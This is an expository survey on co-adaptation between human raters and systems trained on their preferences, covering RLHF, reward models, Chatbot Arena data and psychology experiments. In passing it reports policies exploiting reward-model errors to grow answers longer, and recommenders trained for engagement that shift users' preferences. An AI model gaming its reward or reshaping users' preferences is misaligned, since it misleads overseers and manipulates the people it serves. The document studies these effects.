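# Co-adaptation between human raters and the systems that learn from their preferences

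## The loop between a rater and a system that learns from ratings

In co-adaptation, a human rater and a learning system change in response to each other over the same period. The rater is a person whose judgments the system learns from, such as a paid annotator, a user giving feedback, or the wearer of a motorised leg brace. The learner is the system that developers update using those judgments. Developers train systems this way when good behaviour is easier to recognise than to write a rule for, and most chatbots go through some training of this kind. Changes in the raters complicate this training. After months with a system's output, a rater knows better what such systems can do and may want different things from them.

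A hypothetical press officer uses a writing assistant to summarise meetings. Sometimes the assistant shows her two drafts and she picks one. In January she usually picks the shorter one. The assistant's drafts get longer over the spring, and by June she usually picks the longer one. Her stated preference, meaning what she chooses or reports when asked, has changed. It is much harder to tell whether anything else about her has changed.

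### Two ways of asking

Preference elicitation means collecting such judgments from people in a usable form. A person can give one item a score, which is an absolute rating, or pick the better of two items, which is a pairwise choice. PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, contains ratings from 1,396 people, who scored the responses of 21 language models from 1 to 100. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used pairwise choices. Contractors watched two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each a second or two long, and took three to five seconds to say which was better.

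Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) compare the weaknesses of both forms in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*. People are bad at absolute judgment, so a score of 70 may not mean the same thing on two different days. A pairwise choice needs no scale, but each answer carries little information, and a series of answers can be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A). Ou, Mayer and colleagues ran an experiment in which 360 people steered text summaries or photo colours through six interfaces. They recommend a compromise in which people rank several options at once and show how far apart the ranks are.

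Neither form shows why a person answered as they did. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared the PRISM ratings with a survey in which the same people had said what mattered to them in an AI response. Length, formatting and refusal wording were associated with the ratings at least as strongly as the text measures designed to match the surveyed qualities, even though the survey had no question about length. People differed consistently in how much weight they gave length in their scores, and those whose written comments asked for shorter answers gave it less. But with a median of six conversations per person, the individual weights were hard to estimate. A handful of the press officer's ratings would not show her taste in length, let alone whether it has changed.

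### From choices to a trained system

The usual bridge from choices to numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option a hidden utility u, a number for how much the rater values it, and lets the gap between two utilities set the odds:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)))

Suppose that in January the short draft has a utility of 2.00 for the press officer and the long one 1.15. The gap is 0.85, so she picks the short draft with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.85)), or about 70% of the time. Adding 10 to both utilities doesn't change that probability. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that pairwise data can identify only differences in utility, however much data there is, so a rater who finds both drafts excellent can leave the same record as one who finds both dreadful.

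A reward model extends this from two drafts to any draft. Developers take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single score r(x, y) for a response y to a prompt x, and adjust the parameters until the scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the score is a weighted sum of features of the text, this is logistic regression on the differences between the two drafts' features. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when one option is plainly better.

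The developers then train the learner's policy, the rule by which it chooses what to write, to raise this quantity:

average reward − τ × (divergence from a reference policy)

The reference is usually the model as it was before this stage. The divergence measures how differently the two policies spread probability over possible responses, and τ sets the strength of the penalty for that difference. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards text that scores well because of the reward model's errors. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

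The press officer's lengthening drafts have a precedent in early RLHF. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained models on three datasets, one of them a set of human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. On that dataset, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words), and only 2% of the gain in reward remained when they compared answers of similar length. On technical questions, about half remained. The recorded choices favoured longer answers only slightly, but the reward model's scores tracked length closely and the policy learned from those scores, so answers could grow longer without any change in the raters.

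Replies don't have to get longer as a system learns from ratings. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) kept the average reply of a Meta social chatbot at roughly 50 to 65 tokens over 15 versions, partly by filtering out comparisons whose two replies differed too much in length. The length people prefer also seems to depend on the task. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the winning answers to clinical cases were systematically longer than the losing ones, while *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites evidence that users often prefer short answers to simple requests.

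Writing the score as r(x, y) assumes a fixed preference, because the score then depends only on the prompt and the response, not on the date or what the rater has seen before. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, observe that existing alignment methods generally share this assumption, and offer a formal model in which the reward function can change. Ou and colleagues find the same assumption in interactive optimisation, where a person may change objective partway through and the usual models treat the reversed choice as noise. Christiano and colleagues did prepare for a changing reward function, but in their setup the change was in the estimate, which was updated as new comparisons came in.

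Suppose the press officer compares the same two drafts 100 times in January and 100 times in June, and picks the short one 70 times in January and 40 times in June. A model fitted to all 200 answers would estimate a 55% chance that she picks the short draft, which doesn't match her choices in either month.

### The loop in four steps

When training goes round more than once, the sequence is this:

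1. The learner shows the rater some options.
2. The rater answers.
3. The learner updates.
4. The rater, changed by what the learner has shown, answers again.

How developers collect the answers determines how much the fourth step can occur. In offline RLHF, every comparison shows responses from one starting policy, so the data can't reflect anything a rater learns from the improved learner. In periodic RLHF, developers retrain at intervals and show raters the new policy's responses. In fully online RLHF, the models update as choices arrive. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports that periodic updating improves performance and that shorter intervals improve it more, which gives developers a reason to update more often.

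Developers have been shortening the loop for some time. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), developers collected comparisons of the updated model's answers, added them to their older data, and trained new preference models and policies on the mixture. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes those updates as roughly weekly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a coding assistant whose maker, Cursor, turns users' reactions into rewards and can release a new version every five hours. Cursor calls this approach unusual because most providers train on static datasets or paid labels and release models every few months. At Cursor's pace, one person can use several versions of the model in a day while supplying rewards for training the next.

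### Why an answer changes

Any of six things can lie behind the press officer's switch from short drafts to long ones.

| What changes | How it could produce the June answers |
|---|---|
| The options shown | The long drafts have improved: the extra words now carry deadlines and names. |
| Skill at perceiving differences | She has learned to spot what a short draft leaves out. |
| The acceptance threshold | She used to accept either draft and take the quicker read. Now she wants one she can send unedited, and only the long one will do. |
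| The strategy behind the answer | She would still send the short draft, but picks the long one to teach the assistant to stop dropping details. |
| The preference itself | Shown the same drafts, and noticing the same things in them, she now likes the fuller one better. |
| The pool of raters | The developers average over many users, and those who disliked long drafts have left. |

The last of these can happen without any individual changing. If 60 of 100 users prefer short drafts and half of those 60 stop using the assistant, support for short drafts falls from 60% to 43%, even though every remaining user answers as before.

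Skill is harder to separate from preference because a Bradley–Terry fit cannot distinguish a rater who cares more about a difference from one who sees it more clearly. If the press officer became twice as sensitive to the same difference between her January drafts, the effective gap would rise from 0.85 to 1.70, and she would choose the short draft about 85% of the time instead of 70%. Greater sensitivity would strengthen her choice but not reverse it. For skill to reverse her choice, she would have to notice something new, such as a missing caveat.

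A rater's acceptance threshold, the quality an output must reach before the rater calls it acceptable, is easiest to see where people can reject every option. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two anonymous models, voters can mark both answers as bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, model that vote as one in which the voter perceives even the better answer as falling below their threshold. On pairs of unchanged models, they found such votes rising from month to month, while in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat. In their model, raising the threshold has the same effect on the vote as perceiving lower quality through closer scrutiny, so the voting data cannot distinguish the two.

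The records of a deployed system can mix several of these causes. Nie and colleagues trained a series of reward models on successive batches of annotators' choices. The model trained on data up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of the choices in its own latest batch of logged conversations, but only 56% to 58% in the next three batches. For live conversations, accuracy fell from 61% to 50% to 51%, about chance. By then the annotators were judging conversations with newer versions of the chatbot, so the drop may reflect the changed options alone or a change in the annotators as well. The December model, trained on all the batches, predicted the September choices slightly better than the September model had. This counts somewhat against a reversal of taste, because it suggests that a single scoring function could fit both early and late answers. The evidence is weak, though, since a model of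 that size might distinguish the older conversations by their style and score them differently.

### Induced preferences

Suppose the press officer's own preference did change, and she picked the long draft 30% of the time in January and 60% of the time in June. The assistant's effect is the difference between how she answered in June and how she would have answered in June had the assistant behaved differently. The 30-point rise since January may not measure that effect, because other things may have changed too, such as a new manager who likes detail arriving in March.

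An induced preference is a stated preference that the rater would not have given had the learner behaved in some other, named way. Since people do not answer identically every time, it helps to put this in probabilities. Let p(π) be the chance that she picks the long draft from one fixed pair in June, after living since January with an assistant that follows policy π. Then

induced difference = p(π) − p(π′)

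where π′ is the alternative. With the assistant she actually had, p is 60%. Suppose it would have been 45% had the developers frozen the assistant in January, 55% had the assistant varied its length at random, and 35% had she written her own summaries. The induced difference is then 15 points, 5 points or 25 points. All three figures are correct, and they answer different questions. Someone who says that the assistant induced her preference, and stops there, has not yet made a claim that anyone could check.

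Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, build the same idea into their notation by labelling a user's preferences with the policy that produced them. They compare those preferences with two baselines: the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the user would have developed under a recommender that shows items at random, which stands in for natural change. They measure how much more engaging the chosen items are under the preferences the policy produced than under the baseline preferences. With simulated users, a recommender trained for long-term engagement scores 7.57 against the first baseline and 8.58 against the second, while one that pursues only immediate engagement scores 3.72 and 3.70. It took both comparisons to show that the choice of baseline clearly affects the first recommender's score but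 barely affects the second's.

Holding the rater and the pair of drafts fixed rules out changes in the pool and in the options, but the induced difference may still come from sharper perception, a higher threshold or a new strategy as easily as from a new taste. Calling a preference induced also doesn't imply that it is good or bad. If the press officer now picks long drafts because she learned from the assistant's fuller summaries that readers given more detail stop writing back with questions, her preference is induced relative to the frozen assistant, and she may be glad of it.

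### Loops with a longer record

Estimating such a difference requires repeated measurements of both the person and the learner, and some fields have been making them for longer than language-model developers have. Engineers tune exoskeletons, powered frames worn on the limbs, while wearers are still learning to walk in them, and can check what wearers report against the energy they use. In motor control, the study of how the nervous system directs movement, experimenters have for decades altered the forces on a person's moving hand, waited for the person to adapt, then removed the forces and measured how much of the adaptation remained. Recommender systems are closest to the press officer's case because their raters are also their users. The evidence there includes extensive logs and some direct experiments, including studies cited by Carroll and colleagues in which changing the displayed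 content altered people's behavior, mood or stated preferences.

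## How experience and the act of rating change a rater's answers

A rater's answers can change even when the learner doesn't. Suppose the developers had frozen the press officer's assistant in January, and she had kept comparing the same two drafts until June. She would have used other assistants and might have come to expect more of any assistant. Answering the same question month after month could also have changed her answers, since people partly work out what they want while they answer. Any estimate of the learner's effect on her answers has to allow for both influences.

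### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

On Chatbot Arena, visitors write their own prompts and can vote for either of two models' answers, for a tie, or that both are bad. The site picks the models and reveals their names only after the vote. Chen and colleagues studied 1,260,967 votes cast there between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change. Some of these models were dated releases that vendors publish as unchanging, and the rest had openly published weights. The researchers excluded 23 names that could refer to a changing model, such as undated vendor labels, which left 2,231 pairs.

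In the threshold model introduced earlier, a voter with threshold r, who perceives the quality of the two answers as q_A and q_B, rejects both when

max(q_A, q_B) < r

and otherwise prefers the better one. Suppose a voter sees the two answers as worth 6 and 5 out of 10. With a threshold of 5.5, the voter picks the first. With a threshold of 6.5, the same voter rejects both, while still thinking the first is better.

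Chen and colleagues compared each pair only with itself over time, so a change in which pairs the site showed could not produce a trend. The share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1%, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. By August 2024, the estimated share for a given pair was 17.8 points higher than in May 2023. Few pairs stayed on the site that long, so this estimate combines data from many pairs whose time on the site overlapped. A simpler check uses the fourteen pairs with at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

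Ties stayed about as common as before, so the extra rejections replaced votes for a winner. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model won about two-thirds. Its share fell during 2023, when there were few votes on a small set of models, and then levelled off. Over the seven months covered in 2024, the estimated trend was 0.00 points a month, with a 95% interval of −1.9 to 1.9 points for the total change. Rejections rose by about 14 points over the same months.

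The threshold model alone does not predict that flat line. With a higher threshold, fewer comparisons produce a winner, and the stronger model's share of wins stays the same only if the comparisons that drop out would have split the same way as the rest. Chen and colleagues based their prediction on older research into comparative judgment. A person can pick the better of two answers on a screen without relying on a remembered standard, so a drifting standard should matter much less.

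### Who became harsher, and why

The rise could have come from a change in who voted, harder prompts, unannounced changes in how vendors ran the models, or a redesigned page. Chen and colleagues estimated the rise again on sets of votes that exclude one or another of these possible causes.

| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 | 0.18 |
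| Same voter over time | 1.90 | 0.13 |
| Same voter on the same pair | 2.30 | 0.68 |
| Each voter's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 | 0.13 |
| Easy English prompts with no follow-up | 1.30 | 0.17 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 | 0.16 |
| Within the periods between changes to the page | 1.03 | 0.31 |

The same voters became harsher over time, which a change in the pool of raters can't explain. Later newcomers were also harsher than earlier ones. Someone casting a first recorded vote in August 2024 was 11.6 points more likely to reject a given pair than someone casting one in May 2023. The later newcomers either brought a higher standard from elsewhere or were more critical people to begin with.

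The checks on prompts and models are good but indirect. The log records each prompt's language, whether it involves code or mathematics, and seven kinds of difficulty. Adjusting for all of these leaves a rise of 1.63 points a month. A vendor can also change the hidden instructions or length limits around a fixed model. Such changes would usually alter how much the model writes, so models with stable answer lengths are a useful test. On prompts flagged in the log as recurring often, the estimate was 1.61 points, but its standard error of 0.96 is too large to rule out zero.

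Chen and colleagues explain the rise with adaptation-level theory, which the psychologist Harry Helson set out in 1964. According to the theory, people judge a thing against a reference level formed from their past experience of similar things. As those things improve, the reference level rises, and something that stays the same looks worse. Later psychologists called the result a hedonic treadmill, because improvements stop making people more satisfied. Arena's totals resemble this pattern. Voters rejected both answers 19.4% of the time in the first month and 20.6% in the last, even though a model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023.

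If the reference level reflects long experience, a single strong answer should hardly change it. Chen and colleagues could test this because the site chose which models each voter saw. Voters were no harsher just after seeing a stronger model, and when each voter was compared only with themselves, they were very slightly milder. That fits the theory, but the link to better models remains unproven. The average strength of the models on the site rose almost linearly over those months (a correlation of 0.99 with time), so anything else that grew steadily over the same period would fit equally well. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving some people stronger models and others weaker ones for several weeks, then asking both groups to rate the same saved answers.

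The study is also limited because it is observational and its voters are people curious enough to visit a comparison site. It identifies them by network address, so one "voter" may be several people sharing a connection. The log holds no prompts or answers, so nobody can check whether voters were judging comparable prompts and answers.

The flat line also cannot show that tastes in style stayed the same. If voters had turned against bullet points in 2024, strong models that used many of them would have lost votes and strong models that used few would have gained votes, so the stronger model's share could have stayed flat overall. The flat line does show that voters did not, on the whole, get worse at picking the model that most people rate higher.

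For training, the main consequence is that the meaning of a label such as "acceptable" depends on when the rater gave it. A developer who pools such labels from 2023 and 2024 mixes two standards. The drift was similar for nearly all the frequently judged models, so unchanged models can also help correct for it. Standards can also fall. Chen and colleagues cite an online labour market where average feedback scores rose sharply without a matching improvement in the work.

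### Changes within a sitting

Raters can change much faster than that. In the CIFAR-10H dataset, each annotator labelled 200 small pictures in a row, with an average accuracy of 94.9%. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) identifies 18 annotators whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of the session. The pictures have correct labels, so the drop means these annotators got worse at the task. Most preference data have no correct labels, so the same lapse there would look like a change of mind. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that the conditions of annotation may alter a rater's state partway through chatbot training work, and that the distorted labels may then affect the trained model.

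Repeating items without telling raters gives a rough idea of how much ordinary inconsistency to expect. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled examples of antithesis in research papers, with "annoying" as one of the labels. Of 80 repeated items, one annotator gave 61 the same label as before and the other gave 67. The second annotator called 5.6% of the 2026 items annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the next, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so the annotator's standard seems to have changed abruptly between sittings rather than gradually.

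### Criteria that form during grading

A rater may also start without a complete standard. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners use a tool for building automatic checks on a language model's output. The model's task was to extract the names of people, companies and other entities from tweets. Participants marked outputs as good or bad, and the tool searched for checks that agreed with their marks. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs but discovered those criteria by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift.

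Five participants each changed their criteria in two ways. They added criteria when they saw a new kind of mistake, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them began with a rule that every extracted entity must be a proper noun. After seeing how often the model broke the rule, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. One participant explained, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

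Participants' answers can change for different reasons. A participant who adds a criterion has noticed something new, while one who relaxes "every" to "most" has lowered the threshold for acceptance. Consistent marks could hide either change. One participant twice marked an output as bad to match earlier marks, without believing it was bad.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that more grading would have settled the criteria, because participants were adjusting them to one model's behaviour, and a new model would behave differently. They compare the process to teachers revising a marking scheme as they meet common errors. The study had only nine participants doing one task, so it can't show whether criteria settle after weeks of practice. The doubt has still influenced later tools such as *ValiAssist* (2026), which helps instructors check automatic feedback on programming exercises and lets them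 revise their criteria as they go and look for contradictions.

If criteria depend on the outputs a person happens to see, they are induced in the sense defined earlier, meaning that a model with different faults would have left the participants with different criteria. But nobody in the study graded a different model's outputs for comparison. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), experts and lay users also wrote new criteria while reading outputs, and some of their earlier themes became less frequent. They may have changed their minds about what matters, or the examples may have temporarily narrowed their attention. Asking them again after they had seen different outputs would help to distinguish these explanations.

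### Answers without a settled preference

Psychologists call a preference "constructed" when a person forms it while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. The wording of a question can then change the answer. For example, people choose differently when they hear that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when they hear it has a 10% mortality rate, although the two statements mean the same thing.

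The form of the question also affects a rater's answers. A person may pick A over B in a direct choice but put a higher value on B, which economists call a preference reversal. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) compares the two kinds of answer across 323 earlier experiments. In 232 (72%), people picked the safer option more often than their valuations implied. If the press officer's developers switched from scores to pairwise choices in March, her June answers could differ from her January ones for this reason alone.

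Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that many of the annotations used in training are not preferences. They sort answers into four kinds. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view but must still answer. A constructed preference reflects real considerations, but a different consideration might decide the answer next time. A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the process, such as a misread question. A genuine preference stays fairly steady over time and across different wordings of the question.

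Ghafouri and colleagues draw some of their evidence from PRISM, a dataset of scores from 1 to 100 in which some people happened to rate the same response to the same prompt more than once. One person gave the same chatbot reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because neutrality can seem balanced or evasive. They examined 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points, and classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

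These proportions are weak evidence about annotations in general, because the 44 cases were chosen for being inconsistent. The classification also relied on content. Very different scores for a greeting, for example, counted as a non-attitude on the grounds that people have little reason to prefer one greeting over another. That is a reasonable judgment, but the person may instead have used the scale carelessly. In a wider count that includes near-identical prompts, 136 of 683 pairs of ratings by the same person differed by at least 15 points.

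In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more inconsistent annotators gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. Removing those annotators flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of the prompts, so inconsistency doesn't always average out. Part of the link could come from the scale itself, because a person who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether the filtering would produce a better reward model.

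Researchers mainly disagree about what developers should do with inconsistent answers. On the standard view, someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and a model can learn that. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences, but they argue that non-attitudes are different because those answers contain no information about values, however many a developer collects. They also argue against the simpler explanation that the annotators weren't paying attention, saying that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with the wording and subject of the prompt.

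One answer in January and one in June can't show that a person's preference has changed, because the two might have differed as much on a single afternoon. Someone who scores the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 would appear to have changed a great deal if a study recorded only two of those scores. Repeating the question within each month would show how much the answers ordinarily vary. It would not show whether a press officer had started to read "helpful" as "detailed" instead of "quick to read", because she could apply either meaning consistently.

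### Swapped choices that raters don't notice

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that someone has replaced your choice with the option you rejected. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice. On some trials the experimenters secretly showed them the other face. People noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened, and often gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

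In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with chatbot responses. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs. After four of these comparisons, the next page showed the response they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify the choice. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people objected to none.

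The written justifications are more informative than the headline figure. In 42 cases, people praised features of the response that had been swapped in. In another 69, their reasons matched the response they had originally picked, so they seem to have remembered something of it without noticing or mentioning the swap. Most of the rest were too vague to match to either. Some people who had raised no objection at the time described the swaps when a later questionnaire gave them the chance. Language models did the initial coding of the justifications, which was probably adequate for spotting explicit objections but less certainly so for matching vague sentences to a response.

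The result shows that a fluent justification is weak evidence that someone had a firm reason for choosing. It does not mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because people made their choices before the swap and an ordinary annotation site would have recorded them correctly. Wu also never asked participants to choose again, so the experiment can't show whether their preferences changed.

Wu then tested what would happen if some labels really were wrong, by training reward models on 160,800 comparisons with a random share of them reversed. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved a small model's margin, the average gap between its scores for the preferred and rejected responses. For a larger model, the margin halved at about 33%. Accuracy, the share of test pairs that the model ranked correctly, changed much less. The small model's accuracy dropped by 0.9 points with 10% of labels reversed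 and by 4.5 points with 30%.

A Bradley–Terry calculation shows why the two measures separate. Suppose people pick response A over response B 80% of the time, which corresponds to a utility gap of 1.39. If 30% of the labels are then reversed at random, the recorded share for A becomes

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

and the fitted gap shrinks to 0.49. A still ranks above B, so accuracy on that pair is unchanged while the margin has fallen by almost two-thirds. With half the labels reversed, the gap disappears.

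Wu also found that the effect of errors depends on which pairs are mislabeled. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. To see the effect on a learner's output, Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses. With half the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random, even though the reward model's scores for them kept rising as the number of responses grew.

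Random reversal is a poor model of co-adaptation, however. If raters all come to favour longer drafts, their labels change in the same direction, and the fitted ranking can reverse long before half the labels have changed.

Testing whether a swap changes the preference itself requires a second measurement. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) included one in a study of faces, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*. Their 32 participants in Singapore each chose one face from each of 20 pairs. For ten pairs, they only chose. For five, they also explained their choice while looking at the chosen face, and for the other five, they explained it while looking at the rejected face, presented as their choice. About six minutes later, they rated every face separately. The table gives the average rating of the originally chosen face minus that of the other face,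 in standardised units, for the 25 people who also completed a follow-up about two weeks later.

| What happened after the choice | Minutes later | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Explained the real choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Explained the swapped choice | 0.38 | 0.55 |

The swap pulled ratings towards the face that people believed they had chosen, though on average they still preferred their original choice. After two weeks, the three conditions no longer differed. Taya and colleagues' test was better than the earlier face studies because it removed an order cue. In those studies, the supposedly chosen face always came first during rating, which alone might have raised its score.

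Politics may be different. Wu cites a 2013 experiment in which secretly reversing people's answers to political questions shifted their voting intentions. In a related study of moral attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the reversals at the time, far more than with faces. The shift in voting intentions is a change in stated preference, but only a later measurement could show that it lasts, and the face experiment is a reason not to assume that it does.

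### Choosing something and then liking it more

Making a choice might change what a person likes, even if they report the choice honestly. In the free-choice experiment, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate a set of objects, choose between two that they rated similarly, and rate everything again. Typically the chosen object's rating rises and the rejected one's falls. Psychologists call the combined change the spread, and for decades they took it as evidence of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having acted against some of one's inclinations. People supposedly reduce that discomfort by deciding that the rejected object wasn't so good.

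In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that the same result appears when nobody's preferences change. Ratings are noisy, so two objects with equal ratings may not be equally liked. Suppose someone rates a toaster and a hairdryer at 7 each, but would on average rate the toaster 6 and the hairdryer 8. Offered both, this person will probably take the hairdryer. The second ratings will on average be 6 and 8, and the spread will be

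(8 − 7) − (6 − 7) = 2

although the person feels exactly as before. The choice has revealed a preference that the first ratings missed.

Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated people with fixed preferences and got the full pattern that dissonance theory predicts, including a larger spread between ratings of chosen and rejected options after difficult choices than after easy ones. Developers could see a similar pattern if they picked out pairs of drafts that the press officer had scored equally in January, recorded which draft in each pair she chose in March, and found in June that she scored the chosen drafts higher. They might conclude that using the assistant had changed her taste, but fixed preferences and noisy scores would produce the same record.

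Chen and Risen's own remedy was a control group that did the same tasks but gave both sets of ratings before choosing. A choice made at the end can't affect earlier ratings, so any spread in that group is the artefact, and researchers can subtract it. Their first experiment found no significant effect beyond the artefact. In a second, designed to make the choice feel more important, the effect fell just short of significance.

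Tali Sharot and colleagues told people they were choosing between two holiday destinations shown too briefly to read, when in fact the screen showed strings of nonsense letters. Such a choice can't reveal an existing preference, yet people then gave a higher rating to the destination they believed they had picked. In *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, ratings also rose for the face that people had chosen blindly, and did not change significantly for the other.

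*On the mathematics of the free-choice paradigm* (Selinger and Tapp, 2018) proves that an experimenter can avoid the artefact without a control group, for instance by fixing which two objects to offer before anyone rates anything. If nobody changes, the first and second ratings are two draws from the same distribution, so swapping them leaves the expected spread the same. But swapping them also reverses the sign of the spread, so the expected spread must be zero. The classic design breaks this symmetry because the experimenter uses the first ratings to decide which objects to offer.

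Even in the improved designs, a spread above zero does not necessarily mean that people have formed a new preference. Selinger and Tapp point out that choosing may lead people to think harder about the two objects and rate them more accurately afterwards, which would be a gain in skill in the terms used for the press officer. People may also remember what they chose and try to be consistent, which would be a strategy.

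The effect is small after the correction. Izuma and Murayama pooled four results from studies that dealt with the artefact and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.42. An earlier pooled estimate, without the correction, was 0.61. Four results are not many, and several were weak individually, but together they suggest that choosing does affect later ratings.

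It is uncertain how long the spread between chosen and rejected options lasts. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes two older experiments with conflicting results. In one, with books, the spread stayed constant for half an hour. In the other, with jobs, people leaned towards the rejected option after 4 minutes, towards the chosen one after 15, and neither way after 90. Both used the classic design, so the size of the spread is unreliable in each. A later study by Sharot and colleagues included a control group and followed people for three years. It found a difference from the controls straight after the choice but no significant difference three years later. The controls had not made their choices until then, so the three-year comparison was a poor test of whether the effect lasted.

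## Feedback that depends on how the learner is doing

Some raters change their answers even though what they want stays the same, because they are using the answers to teach. A piano teacher may praise a beginner for getting through a piece slowly, then criticise the same pupil a year later for playing it no faster. The teacher's idea of good playing hasn't changed, but anyone who took the praise as a measure of the playing alone would conclude that it had.

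*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, an early method for training a learner with live feedback. The learner predicts how strongly a person will praise or criticise each action, then takes the action with the highest prediction. Ordinary users taught it two tasks without anyone programming a reward. But the prediction depends only on the situation and the action, so if a person praises an action and later criticises it, TAMER can only revise its estimate of how good the action is.

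### The same detour, praised and criticised

Trainers often praise less as training goes on, perhaps because the learner has improved or because they themselves are tired. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) designed an experiment whose results tiredness could not explain. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. After each step, the worker set a slider between −50 and 50, with scolding and a mild electric shock labelled on the negative side and praise and treats on the positive side.

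Each worker watched three rounds. In the first two, the dog walked straight through the green tiles, took a safe but slow detour around them, or took the shortest safe path, depending on the worker's group. In the last round, every dog took the same detour. The researchers had scripted every move, so the feedback had no effect on the dog. The table shows how workers scored the first step of the detour in the last round.

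| What the dog did in the first two rounds | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Walked through the green tiles | 9.8 | 24.0 |
| Took the detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Took the shortest safe path | −10.8 | −18.0 |

People who had seen the dog do worse mildly praised the same step that everyone else criticized. The first group's feedback differed significantly from that of each other group, and the other groups did not differ significantly from one another. This feedback is policy-dependent, meaning that it depends on how well the learner currently performs as well as on the action.

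The experiment shows more clearly that feedback depended on the dog's earlier performance than why it did. Workers in the first group may have praised the detour to encourage the dog, or because it looked good after two bad rounds, just as an unchanged answer can look worse once people are used to better ones. Workers who saw the detour three times may also have been annoyed that two rounds of feedback had changed nothing. MacGlashan and colleagues don't report how many people took part, and each person trained one dog for only three rounds.

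### Measuring an action against the learner's usual behaviour

MacGlashan and colleagues model this kind of feedback with a quantity called the advantage. Let s be a situation and a an action. Q(s,a) is the total future reward that the learner can expect if it takes a and then follows its current policy. V(s) is what it can expect if it follows its policy from the start, which is the average of Q over all the actions, weighted by how often the learner takes each. Then

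A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

A positive advantage means that the action is better than what the learner usually does in that situation.

Suppose the press officer scores her assistant's drafts one at a time, and each score is the draft's advantage. A short draft with details missing is worth 2 to her, a long, complete draft 5, and a short, complete draft 8. These values stay the same all year. In January, 90% of the assistant's drafts are short with details missing and 10% are long and complete, so V is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3. By June, 90% are short and complete and 10% are long and complete, so V is 7.7.

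| Draft | Value to her (Q) | Score in January | Score in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, details missing | 2 | −0.3 | −5.7 |
| Long, details included | 5 | +2.7 | −2.7 |
| Short, details included | 8 | +5.7 | +0.3 |

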